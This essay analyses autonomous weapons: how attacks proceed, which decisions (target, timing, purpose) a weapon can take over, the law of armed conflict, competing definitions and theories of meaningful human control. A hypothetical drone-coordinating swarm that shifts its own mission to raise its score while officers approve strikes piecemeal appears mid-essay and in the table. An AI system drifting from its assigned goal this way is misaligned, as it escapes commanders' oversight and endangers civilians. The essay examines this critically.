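# Weapons That Choose Targets, Start Attacks or Change Their Mission: The Hard Cases for Human Control

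## How a weapon carries out an attack, and what the law asks of the people who order it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has switched it on or launched it, selects targets and applies force to them without anyone intervening again. States and lawyers disagree about the exact definition, but the broader versions cover many weapons, some of them old. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, counts several kinds already in service. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists gun systems on warships that shoot down incoming missiles, protection systems on tanks and other vehicles, some "loitering" munitions (flying bombs that circle over an area until their sensors register a target) and mines. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial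 intelligence; a mine can work with a fuse that reacts to weight.

Armed forces have mostly used these weapons within narrow limits, except for mines. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the report of a 2014 ICRC meeting of 21 states and 13 independent experts, described weapons that tended to be fixed in place, in simple and mostly unpopulated surroundings, and to fire at objects rather than people. Twelve years later, the ICRC reported that typical use was much the same, and that an operator supervised almost all such weapons in real time. It also reported that military interest and money were moving towards AI in targeting, swarms, and a wider range of targets and situations.

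### The steps of an attack

An attack is a sequence of actions that militaries call the "kill chain" or the "detect-to-engage" sequence. Writers divide it differently, but seven steps cover it: find, identify, track, select, decide, engage and assess.

Suppose two states are at war and the crew of a warship finds a contact on radar, sixty nautical miles away. The crew then has to identify the contact, perhaps by comparing its radio and radar emissions with those of known ships or by having an aircraft go and look. Meanwhile, the crew continuously tracks its position and course. Next, the crew selects the target, deciding to attack this particular ship and not the tanker four miles behind it. Whether and when to fire is a separate decision, because the crew may have reason to wait even when the ship is a lawful target. A ferry may be passing close by, or a better shot may be likely in an hour.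 Engagement runs from launch to impact. Afterwards, someone has to assess what the missile hit and whether the ship can still fight.

Computers have long been part of this sequence. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes SAGE, the American air defence network of the late 1950s. SAGE combined reports from radars around the edge of the continental United States into tracks of approaching aircraft and showed operators which defences were in range. The operators then gave the order. A machine can therefore do much of the finding and tracking while people still select targets and decide whether to fire.

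That is why selecting targets and using force matter more than the other steps. In 2014 the ICRC treated acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets as "critical" functions. Its 2026 definition is based on selecting targets and applying force to them. This seems the better definition, because a machine that only tracks an object does not harm anyone.

### A guided missile and a ship that the operator has chosen

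Back on the warship, the commander decides to fire. An operator gives the missile the target's position, course and speed, and launches it. After launch, nobody on the warship controls the missile. It flies to the area on its own navigation. Near the end, a small radar in its nose, called the seeker, picks up the target's echo, and the steering computer keeps correcting the course until the missile hits.

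CNAS calls weapons of this kind "fire-and-forget" munitions, which home in on a specific target or aimpoint that a person has selected. An early example is the American Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that used hydrophones around its body to steer towards a submarine's noise. It was first used in combat in May 1943. The BAT, a radar-guided anti-ship glide bomb, followed in 1945.

The missile steers itself, but a person has made the important decisions: which ship to attack, when, and for what purpose (to keep the enemy away from a convoy, say). This is bounded autonomy, meaning independent action within limits that people set and the weapon cannot change. The ICRC does not count such a missile as an autonomous weapon, because "locking on" to a target that a person has already defined is not selection. The ICRC (2021) had earlier distinguished such missiles from autonomous weapons by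 whether a person chooses the specific target.

A missile with bounded autonomy can still hit the wrong target. Its seeker may lock on to the wrong ship if two sail close together, or on to an enemy decoy. The ICRC similarly says that anyone who uses a bomb guided by laser or satellite signal has to understand the guidance well enough to judge how smoke or false signals will affect it. But when a missile of this kind goes astray, one can at least say what it was meant to hit, because a person chose the target.

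The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the American armed forces fielded in the early 1980s, is a harder case because it could fly so far that its target would have moved by the time it arrived. Operators fired it along a bearing, with an estimate of the range. If it detected no target at the end of that flight, according to CNAS, it began a radar search of the area that the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. A ship with top speed *v* can be anywhere within a distance *vt* of its last known position after a time *t*, so the area to search is π(*vt*)². At 30 knots, half an hour gives a circle with a radius of 15 nautical miles and an area of about 700 square nautical miles. Doubling the time quadruples the area. The missile could hit any other ship inside the circle by mistake. The operator had a particular enemy ship in mind, but the missile's software determined which ship,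 if any, to strike. No crew ever fired this missile in combat, and it has since left service.

### Activation, sensors and target profiles

A person chooses the ship before activating the fire-and-forget missile, whereas the searching missile selects its target after a person has activated it. Activation is the human act of switching on or launching a weapon, after which the weapon may act on data from its own sensors. An attack by an autonomous weapon needs no further human act after activation.

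A weapon's sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio waves, depending on the weapon. Software, or the fuse in a simple mine, checks the reading against a target profile, which the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes as a "generalized approximation of a type of target". The profile might be the radar signature of a class of warship, or the shape and heat of a tank. The American search weapons that CNAS describes compare sensor readings with a library of approved targets and do not attack if they find no match. "Selecting" a target is a technical word for this matching and does not imply deliberation.

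A profile describes a type of target, so the person who activates the weapon knows the type but not the individual target. According to the ICRC, users do not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. An attack can go wrong in several ways. The profile may not correspond to a lawful target, the sensor may misread, the software or fuse may fail, or the shot may miss. The profile problem is the hardest of these to fix through engineering, because it can occur even when everything else works. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians fleeing the fighting may drive trucks of the same shape, and even a perfect sensor would match those trucks to the profile.

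### "In", "on" and "out of the loop"

Much of the debate uses three phrases to describe the human's role. When a person is "in the loop", the system performs a task and then waits for the person to act before it continues. When a person is "on the loop", the system can complete the sequence alone while the person watches and can stop it. The Patriot air defence system and the Aegis system on American warships, both in service since the 1980s, have such modes for raids too large for operators to handle shot by shot. "Out of the loop" means that nobody takes part after activation. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine of 1979, worked that way. Anchored to the sea floor, it listened for hostile submarines, ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo when it detected a match.

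The shorthand is useful but can mislead, because it describes whether a person can step in while the sequence runs, not who chose the target. After an operator launches a fire-and-forget missile at a chosen ship, nobody is in or on the loop, though a person decided which ship to strike, when and why. Conversely, a supervisor may be "on the loop" of an air defence system without having chosen any of the aircraft or missiles it fires at. CNAS also points out that American policy does not require a person in or on the loop throughout an attack, contrary to a common belief.

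### What the law requires of those who order an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has no special rules for autonomous weapons, and its general rules on attack apply to them. The main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49(1) defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so a weapon that only returns fire still carries out attacks.

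Under the basic rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Those last words matter a good deal for weapons that strike long after activation, because an object's status can change in the meantime. A civilian truck that carries soldiers to the front is a military objective while it does so but, as a rule, not the day after. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian (Article 50(1)) and that a house or school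 is not in military use (Article 52(3)). Article 51(4) also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.

Proportionality concerns the harm that an attack on a lawful target does to nearby civilians. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbid an attack when the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker estimates both the harm and the advantage before the attack, based on what one could reasonably foresee, and the treaty gives no formula for weighing them against each other.

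Article 57 sets out precautions, the practical steps needed to follow the other two rules. The people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm turns out to be excessive.

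These duties fall on people. Article 57(2)(a) places them on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC concludes that the users of an autonomous weapon must meet the requirements, not the weapon. In its view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must judge whether the attack is lawful and answer for that judgement. Some lawyers read Article 57 more loosely, as requiring a certain analysis without settling who or what performs it. The wording gives this reading a little support. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack, in Article 57(2)(b), doesn't specify who must act, and it applies when a problem "becomes apparent", without specifying to whom. This hardly matters for a missile that flies for a few minutes, but it matters more for a weapon that searches for hours with nobody watching.

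The ship example needs a caveat, because the Protocol was written mainly with land in mind.

Article 49(3) applies these rules to warfare that may affect civilians or civilian objects on land, and otherwise leaves the law of naval war unchanged. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions". Kraska's *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea* (2025) identifies three important differences between naval law and the law on land, which are subtle but can shape a commander's choices. The core rules still apply at sea. IIHL's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), a set of non-binding guidelines by officials and other experts, applies IHL from the first use of armed force. An ICRC overview of the manual lists warships as military objectives, along with merchant ships that directly help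 the enemy's military action.

Paragraph 78 of the manual requires those who fire missiles to respect the rules on target discrimination, even when the target is over the horizon. According to the commentary in *Methods and means of warfare at sea* (2010), the wording caused a severe dispute. Some wanted specific rules for weapons that reach beyond the user's sight, while others thought the general principles were enough.

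States are now having much the same argument about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) points out. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. In November 2026 it received two more years to develop an instrument that may or may not be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

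When a commander fires the guided missile at a chosen ship, the legal duties clearly apply in the minutes before launch, when the commander knows the ship, the time and the reason. If a weapon waits or searches after activation, lawyers disagree about whether the attack begins at activation or only when the sensors register a match. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, since no person need take part after that, and concludes that the user must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of its operation. That is difficult for a user who does not know what the weapon will hit.

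## Three decisions a weapon can take over: which target, when to attack, and for what purpose

A commander who fires a guided missile at a chosen ship has decided what to hit, when to attack and why. A weapon can take over some of these decisions without taking over the others. Someone who lays a mine at the mouth of a harbour knows what the mine is for, but not which ship it will sink or when. Writers on autonomous weapons often place these weapons on a single scale from full human control to full machine control, which suggests that all three decisions pass to the weapon together.

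### Five levels of control

One well-known scale comes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, took it over and altered levels 4 and 5. Their version runs as follows:

- **L1:** a person selects the targets and starts any attack.
- **L2:** a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
- **L3:** a program selects the targets, but a person must approve before the attack.
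- **L4:** a program selects and engages targets while a person supervises, with the power to override it and abort the attack.
- **L5:** a program selects targets and starts the attack with no further human involvement, on the basis of mission goals that people defined at the planning or activation stage.

L1 to L3 keep a person "in the loop", L4 puts the person "on the loop", and L5 has nobody in or on the loop. The levels are more informative than these terms because they distinguish an officer who picks one target from a list (L2) from an officer who can only accept or reject the software's choice (L3).

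Each step up the scale hands over something different. At L2 the program takes over the search for candidate targets, and at L3 it also takes over the selection. A person must still approve each attack at L3, but at L4 the weapon fires unless a person objects. At L5 the weapon performs the same tasks as at L4, but without a human supervisor.

As a result, the scale leaves out some ordinary arrangements. Suppose the commander of the warship picks out an enemy frigate, but a ferry is passing close to it. The commander tells the fire-control software to launch as soon as the ferry is five miles clear. This is not L1, because the software starts the attack, and it is not L4 or L5, because a person selected the target. The scale covers a weapon that selects the target while a person decides when to strike, but not the reverse.

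Amoroso and Tamburrini's own proposal has a related difficulty. They would normally require L1 or L2 but would accept L3 for "deliberate" targeting, meaning attacks on objectives that people already know about and can locate with reasonable certainty. Their reason is that people made the real targeting decision when they planned the mission. That seems right, but it means L3 covers both a program that works through a list people wrote and a program that finds a truck nobody knew about. The level describes the last exchange between the person and the machine, but the important decision may have come much earlier.

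The scale also does not cover goals until L5, where they are fixed before the weapon sets off. Adding an L6 for weapons that revise their own goals would not capture every case, because a weapon can change its goal while people still make other decisions. Imagine software that coordinates a group of drones, with orders to protect a bridge. After some hours it starts to prioritise supply trucks twenty kilometres away, because destroying them raises its mission score. It still submits every strike to an officer for approval. Each strike is at L3, yet the mission has changed, and an officer who sees one truck at a time may well not notice.

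If either a person or the weapon can make each of the three decisions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. A scale on which the weapon takes over one more decision at each step can include only four of them. There is also no obvious way to rank a weapon that chooses only the target against one that chooses only when to attack. Ranking them requires a moral and legal judgment about which decision matters more, and that judgment can't be derived from the layout of a scale.

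### The American definition turns on target selection

American policy draws the line at one decision, the selection of the target. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 edition, which it replaced, had "human operator". The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out the missing word, but also noted that the new edition defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so the deletion probably changes little. The wording dates from January 2023, and later editions may differ. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update, with a review every year.

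A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla or tank formation counts as a group, but a class of ship or a model of tank does not. An operator who orders a strike on the flotilla north of the island has therefore selected the targets. A weapon that carries out an order to strike any frigate of a given class is autonomous, because the operator has not selected the targets.

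Within that limit, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators, rank the selected targets and home in on them. It may also control the "timing of when to fire". The weapon in the case of the frigate and the ferry is therefore semi-autonomous under American policy, even though software determines when it attacks.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous then depends on what "select" means. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, quotes a complaint about the earlier edition from Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford: "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" The 2023 glossary defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Because the identification must be "for engagement", a program that finds ten vehicles has selected none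 of them until someone, or something, marks one for attack. The distinction is still thin. If the program points out the ten vehicles and the operator taps one, the operator has selected it, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous however little the operator knows about that vehicle.

The category also depends on how people use a weapon. Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A missile that meets this condition on the open sea might not meet it in a crowded strait, even with the same hardware and software.

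The American definitions leave out mines and purpose. The directive does not cover mines, though an armed mine engages targets without further intervention. Purpose does come up in the directive's rules on design and approval. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise stop or get more input from an operator. Senior officials must review an approved autonomous weapon again if its "intended mission sets" change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive's drafters seem to have assumed that people assign missions and weapons carry them out.

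### The Red Cross definition brings in the moment of attack

The ICRC's 2021 position is also based on selecting targets and applying force to them, but it includes timing too. Because a sensor reading triggers the strike, the user doesn't know the specific target or exactly when the strike will happen.

So the ICRC names two of the three decisions, which target and when to attack, while the American definition names one. The ICRC treats the two as results of the same fact, which is true of the weapons it has in mind. A mine that reacts to whatever passes leaves both the victim and the time of the attack undecided. In the case of the frigate and the ferry, a person has chosen the ship and the software decides when to attack, so the ICRC's definition would probably leave it out. Some of the ICRC's worry about timing would still apply, because if the software waits for three hours, a second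 ferry may arrive or the frigate may surrender.

The timing of an attack can also be more predictable than its target. A crew that fired the old Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile would have known roughly when any strike would come, but not for certain which ship it would hit.

Recent American doctrine treats starting an action as a separate issue. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes a revision of targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The doctrine says that in current systems "a human initiates actions" and describes an expected move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". "Actions" may cover much besides attacks. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always in the loop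 for critical operational decisions.

### Roff's three kinds of self-direction

Neither definition covers purpose, but Roff's research does. Delegates at the meetings in Geneva had kept discussing the same two or three examples of autonomous weapons, and the ICRC asked for better data. Roff used public sources to compile a database of 284 weapon systems already deployed by the five largest arms exporters (Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany). She recorded which of about twenty capabilities each system had, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing.

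She then combined the capabilities into three indices: self-mobility (moving without someone steering), self-direction (identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Conn reports that most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, while few if any had capabilities for self-determination.

These figures are ten years old and should not be used to describe the weapons of 2026, but the distinction between self-mobility and the three decisions is more durable. A cruise missile that finds its own way across 1,000 kilometres to a building someone has chosen is highly self-mobile, yet it has taken over none of the three decisions. The distinction is useful because most people think a machine that moves by itself looks autonomous and a mine on the sea floor does not.

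Roff's indices don't match the three decisions exactly. Self-direction is close to the choice of target and self-determination to the choice of purpose, but no index separately measures the choice of when to attack. Self-determination also includes communication and planning, but a drone can tell its neighbours where it is or replan its route around a storm without changing the purpose of its mission.

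Her reading of the trend may matter more than the indices. She expected militaries to give weapons "more things and vaguer tasks". An order to sink a particular frigate leaves nothing to interpret, but if the order is to keep a strait open, someone or something has to work out whether a coastal radar, a fuel depot or a fishing boat with a radio stands in the way. The commander has still set the aim, but the vaguer it is, the more the software determines what it means in practice. Purpose can therefore pass to a weapon gradually, without the weapon ever dropping its orders.

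### Building a definition from parts

These schemes divide the subject so differently that a single definition may not serve every use. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft of November 2026, that none can, and they sort the existing definitions into two families.

The US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch share the "standard view", which covers only systems that can select and engage targets. Lundgren and Wood find it both too broad and too narrow. Read literally, it includes attack dogs and human soldiers, and possibly a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. But it excludes a weapon that cannot select and engage targets because of a temporary fault, so a strict reader could conclude that a treaty with this wording did not apply to broken weapons.

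The "demanding view" sets a higher bar. A British definition of 2017, since superseded, required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) required an artificial agent that changes its own internal states to reach a goal. Lundgren and Wood have two main objections to such definitions. First, a government can use a strict definition to declare that it has no autonomous weapons. Second, they think a weapon that rewrites its own rules after testing could not pass the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, so making this ability part of the definition decides the debate in favor of a ban before it begins. The second objection is a little unfair to Taddeo and Blanchard, whose definition says that a weapon "may also" be able to change its rules but does not require it.

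Lundgren and Wood's alternative starts from a base definition close to the standard view. An autonomous weapon system is a machine-based weapon system that, if it works properly and someone has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Users then add modules for the purpose at hand. Four are central:

- the level of autonomy, including whether the system can modify its own "programming, approaches, or goals";
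- the functions in which it is autonomous (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess);
- whether its designers meant it to be lethal;
- whether it attacks people or equipment.

Six narrower modules cover movement and offensive or defensive use, swarming, explosive force, electronic warfare, cyber operations and information warfare. A munition that seeks out radars might then be defined as a machine-based weapon system that is used against equipment, finds, targets and engages it autonomously, and cannot modify its goals.

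This is the only framework here that can record all three decisions. It treats "target" and "engage" as separate functions and records goals separately from both. But it puts goals in the same module as the overall level of autonomy, which Lundgren and Wood regard as a sliding scale. This encourages the old mistake of treating a change of goal as just a higher degree of autonomy. Their general definition of autonomous systems also requires that the machine's processes serve a goal, task or mission "set by a human deployer". On a strict reading, a swarm that had replaced its mission would no longer qualify, though most people would want to call it autonomous. In practice, states have argued for over ten years about one definition, and it isn't obvious that they would agree more easily on ten modules.

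### Six systems on three dimensions

Target, timing and purpose are best considered separately, by asking whether a person decided each one or left it to the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves treat L4 as a possible level for defensive systems such as the American Phalanx gun. The other entries in the last two columns of the table follow from the wording of the scale and the directive.

| System | Which target | When to attack | For what purpose | Level | Directive 3000.09 |
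|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile fired at a chosen ship | Person | Person | Person | L1 | Semi-autonomous |
| Naval mine | Weapon, among passing vessels that fit its profile | Weapon, perhaps months after laying | Person, at laying | L5 | Outside the directive |
| Ship-defence gun in automatic mode | Weapon, among incoming objects | Weapon, unless the supervisor stops it | Person | L4 | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
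| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Weapon, among radars that fit its profile | Weapon, while it circles | Person | L5 | Autonomous |
| Drone with autonomous terminal guidance | Person, who marks one vehicle on a screen | Person | Person | L1 | Semi-autonomous |
| Hypothetical swarm that retasks itself | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon, at least in part | None | Autonomous |

The drone with terminal guidance has the same entries as the guided missile. Its software may be far more modern, with a trained image classifier instead of a simple radar seeker, but a person still picks the vehicle and commits the drone to the attack. If the operator marks only a stretch of road and the software attacks whichever vehicle it finds there, the drone belongs with the loitering munition, though the two versions of the drone might look identical from outside.

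The mine, the gun and the loitering munition also share a pattern. In all three, the weapon chooses the target and the moment of attack, while people decide the purpose. Yet a gun that fires for a few seconds at objects heading for the ship, with its crew watching, is surely less worrying than a mine that nobody watches for half a year. The three dimensions show which decisions the weapon takes over but not how much freedom it has, which depends on the area, the duration, the kind of target and whether someone can intervene. American policy takes some of this into account. It normally requires a special review by senior officials for an unsupervised munition that seeks out radars, but not for a supervised system that defends a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack and fires only at equipment.

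The mine's entry under purpose needs a qualification. Its purpose never changes, but it can become obsolete. If the war ends and nobody clears the minefield, the mine stays armed for a purpose that no one has any longer. A change in circumstances can therefore leave a weapon with a fixed mission doing something people no longer want.

The swarm, which is hypothetical, is the only system in the table that has taken over all three decisions. It has no level because L5 assumes that people defined the goals in advance. Under the directive it is autonomous, in the same category as the loitering munition, so the American definition would not reflect the additional decisions it has taken over.

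Which decisions a weapon has taken over depends on where one draws the weapon's boundary. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides "when and what to strike" should count as a weapon system in its own right. The table assumes that a person chose the guided missile's target ship. If targeting software chose the ship and passed the coordinates to the same ordinary missile, a machine would have made that decision. One therefore has to look at the whole sequence, from finding a target to engaging it, and not only at the munition.

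### The objection that no machine is autonomous

Some people think it is wrong to say that a weapon makes decisions, because it only runs its program. In philosophy and law, autonomy usually means the capacity to make genuine choices, which a mine lacks. Engineers mean only that a system carries out a task while nobody directs it. Lundgren and Wood accept most of this objection, writing that machines "execute processes" and do not make decisions in any sense that matters to ethics or law. Saying that a weapon "decided" can also do harm, because it draws attention away from the people who wrote the target profile and ordered the launch. Roff made a related point with what British officials call the empty hangar problem. People will always decide to use these systems, and nobody expects to open a hangar and find that the aircraft has gone to war on its own initiative.

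The objection is right about machines, which only execute their programs, but the difficulty concerns people. Saying that a weapon has "taken over" a decision means only that no person made it. Someone chose the ship that a guided missile sinks, but nobody chose the particular ship that a mine sinks. That human decision is missing whether we call the mine autonomous, automatic or merely dangerous.

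A critic could reply that the minelayer did decide to sink any vessel with a certain signature that passed during the next three months. That is fair, and it shows that each decision can be more or less specific. A person can choose this ship, this flotilla, any warship of this class, or whatever matches the profile. The time can be now, within the next twenty minutes, or any point before the battery runs out. The purpose can be as narrow as sinking one frigate or as wide as winning control of a sea. The American distinction between a specific group and a general class is one place to draw the line, and it is fairly clear. But an order to attack a general class may leave the weapon very little to decide in waters that hold only enemy warships, and far too much in a strait full of ferries.

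## What counts as human control

Suppose a commander sends a weapon into a strait with orders to attack any warship of a certain class for the next six hours. Some writers would call that human control because the commander has fixed the target profile, the area and the time. Others would say that a person must consider each ship before the weapon strikes it. Both groups use the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini think the phrase caught on partly because it is vague enough for governments with different positions to support.

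### Control over each attack

The phrase goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British organisation Article 36. The British government had told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of armed conflict. Both statements could hardly be British policy unless "control" meant very little.

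Article 36 set out what human control should involve. The people who plan and carry out an attack need information about the target area, the mission's aims, why any particular object has come up as a target, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

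These conditions apply to each attack. One attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the effects. Setting the parameters of a mission is not enough, because someone would do that even for a fully autonomous weapon. On this view, the commander in the strait loses control when the weapon starts a second attack that nobody has considered, even if the second ship is a lawful target.

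It is hard to define a single attack. A salvo at a line of tanks is presumably one attack, and a drone that destroys one radar in the morning and another thirty kilometres away in the afternoon has made two. Much of what militaries want these weapons to do falls between those cases.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) distinguishes people who see meaningful control as a way of making sure that weapons can comply with existing law from people who see it as an additional rule. Under an additional rule, a weapon could satisfy distinction and proportionality and still be illegal, so supporters of the rule need to explain what problem it solves that existing law doesn't. Article 36 answers that proportionality requires a moral judgement, and that the law has force because people who could break it choose to follow it. A machine that calculates an answer makes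 no such choice. This argument is about the nature of law, so it will not persuade someone who cares only about how many civilians die.

### How much an operator has to know

Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. The person fires the weapon but knows nothing about the target or the consequences, so the control is "far from meaningful".

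In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who campaign on the subject, proposed a very demanding standard for human control. Under it, a commander must be fully aware of the target area, be able to react to any change since the attack was planned, think actively about the attack with enough time to deliberate, and be able to suspend or abort it quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have fought without a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. If almost no one in history has met this standard, it cannot help much in identifying what is new about autonomy.

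One way to work out what counts as human control is to look at how armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies on sensors and computers for all the information about it. In a planned air strike, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may have chosen the target, and the pilot only delivers the weapon. At least 30 countries have had defensive systems that can fire without a person approving each shot. Crews control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, switching them on, and watching so that they can turn them off.

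From these examples, Horowitz and Scharre derive three components of meaningful control:

- the operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful;
- designers have built and tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it, so that people can control it effectively.

Fire-and-forget missiles pass this test even though nobody can recall them, because a trained operator knows how the missile will behave and what its limits are. No single person needs to know everything, as long as each person answers for their own part. Control fails if people act without the information they need or use a weapon whose behaviour they don't understand. Using a weapon without understanding it is more dangerous when the weapon is autonomous, because a single fault could lead to attacks on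 many wrong targets.

This standard is more realistic than ICRAC's, but it has a built-in bias. A test based on what today's weapons have in common, and on the assumption that people control them, can hardly show that a weapon in common use lacks control. The second component also leaves open how much a commander needs to know about a target that the weapon has not yet found.

### What the person is there to do

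Amoroso and Tamburrini approach the problem by asking what the person is for, and they identify three roles.

The person's first role is to be a "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm. Image-recognition software makes mistakes that no person would. In adversarial tests, where researchers deliberately try to fool the software, it has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Even if machines made fewer errors overall, a person could still catch some of them.

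The person must also be an "accountability attractor", meaning that someone can be held criminally responsible if an attack by the weapon breaks the law. The person must be a "moral agency enactor" too, so that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The philosopher Susanne Burri disagrees with this last requirement. She argues that an algorithm does not insult the soldier it attacks, just as a lion does not insult the animal it hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this treats a decision about someone's life as a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier may spare an enemy whom the law would allow them to kill.

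A person can fill one of the three roles without filling the others. An officer who signs the order for a six-hour mission may be answerable for it, but cannot act as a fail-safe if asleep when the weapon finds a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini require all three roles in every case, so by their standard control is lost if any role is missing.

They also explain how a commander can lose control without any malfunction, using a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome *x* if there is an order such that:

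1. if the commander gives it, *x* happens in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if the commander does not give it, *x* does not happen.

The phrase "relevantly similar" causes difficulty because the commander has to be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one in the plan. If the enemy moves a mobile radar from an empty field to the grounds of a school, a weapon built to attack radars may work perfectly and still produce an outcome that the commander did not control.

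Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise enough control when they plan the attack. Planning may give commanders enough control over an attack on a known bridge, but it gives them much less when the weapon has to look for targets of opportunity among civilians.

### Control with nobody at the controls

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that having a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful human control. That person may be able to influence one part of the process but not the part that matters morally. They may also lack information or options, or be unable to respond properly under the circumstances.

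Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their own account on "guidance control", an idea from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophy of free will. Devitt (2021) explains in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people have guidance control over an action if they can reason it through beforehand, can change their minds for ethical reasons, and reach the decision by their own reasoning rather than through coercion or manipulation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions for human control.

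The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the commander would not attack a ship that has surrendered, the weapon must not attack it either. The "tracing" condition requires that the system's actions can always be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and that they are responsible for it.

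Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon, so a more autonomous weapon may be under better control than a simpler one. Devitt imagines a child walking into a building after a projectile has been fired at it. An ordinary projectile would still hit the building, but one that detected the child and aborted without a human command would act more as the commander would have wished.

Devitt would not necessarily call this control. An expert archer controls a shot by sensing the changing wind and releasing the arrow during a lull. If the arrow had stabilisers that steered it back to its planned path, she says, no human would control it, but it would still follow human intent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition concerns this kind of agreement between a machine and people's reasons. So writers who say "control" may mean how much a person directs the weapon, or how faithfully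 the weapon carries out what the person wanted. A remotely piloted drone with a careless pilot is under plenty of control in the first sense, but perhaps little in the second.

Tracking can fail even when a weapon works exactly as designed, for example when a mine stays active after the war has ended. Tracing fails if the programmer, the commander and the operator each understand part of the system but nobody understands how the parts behave together.

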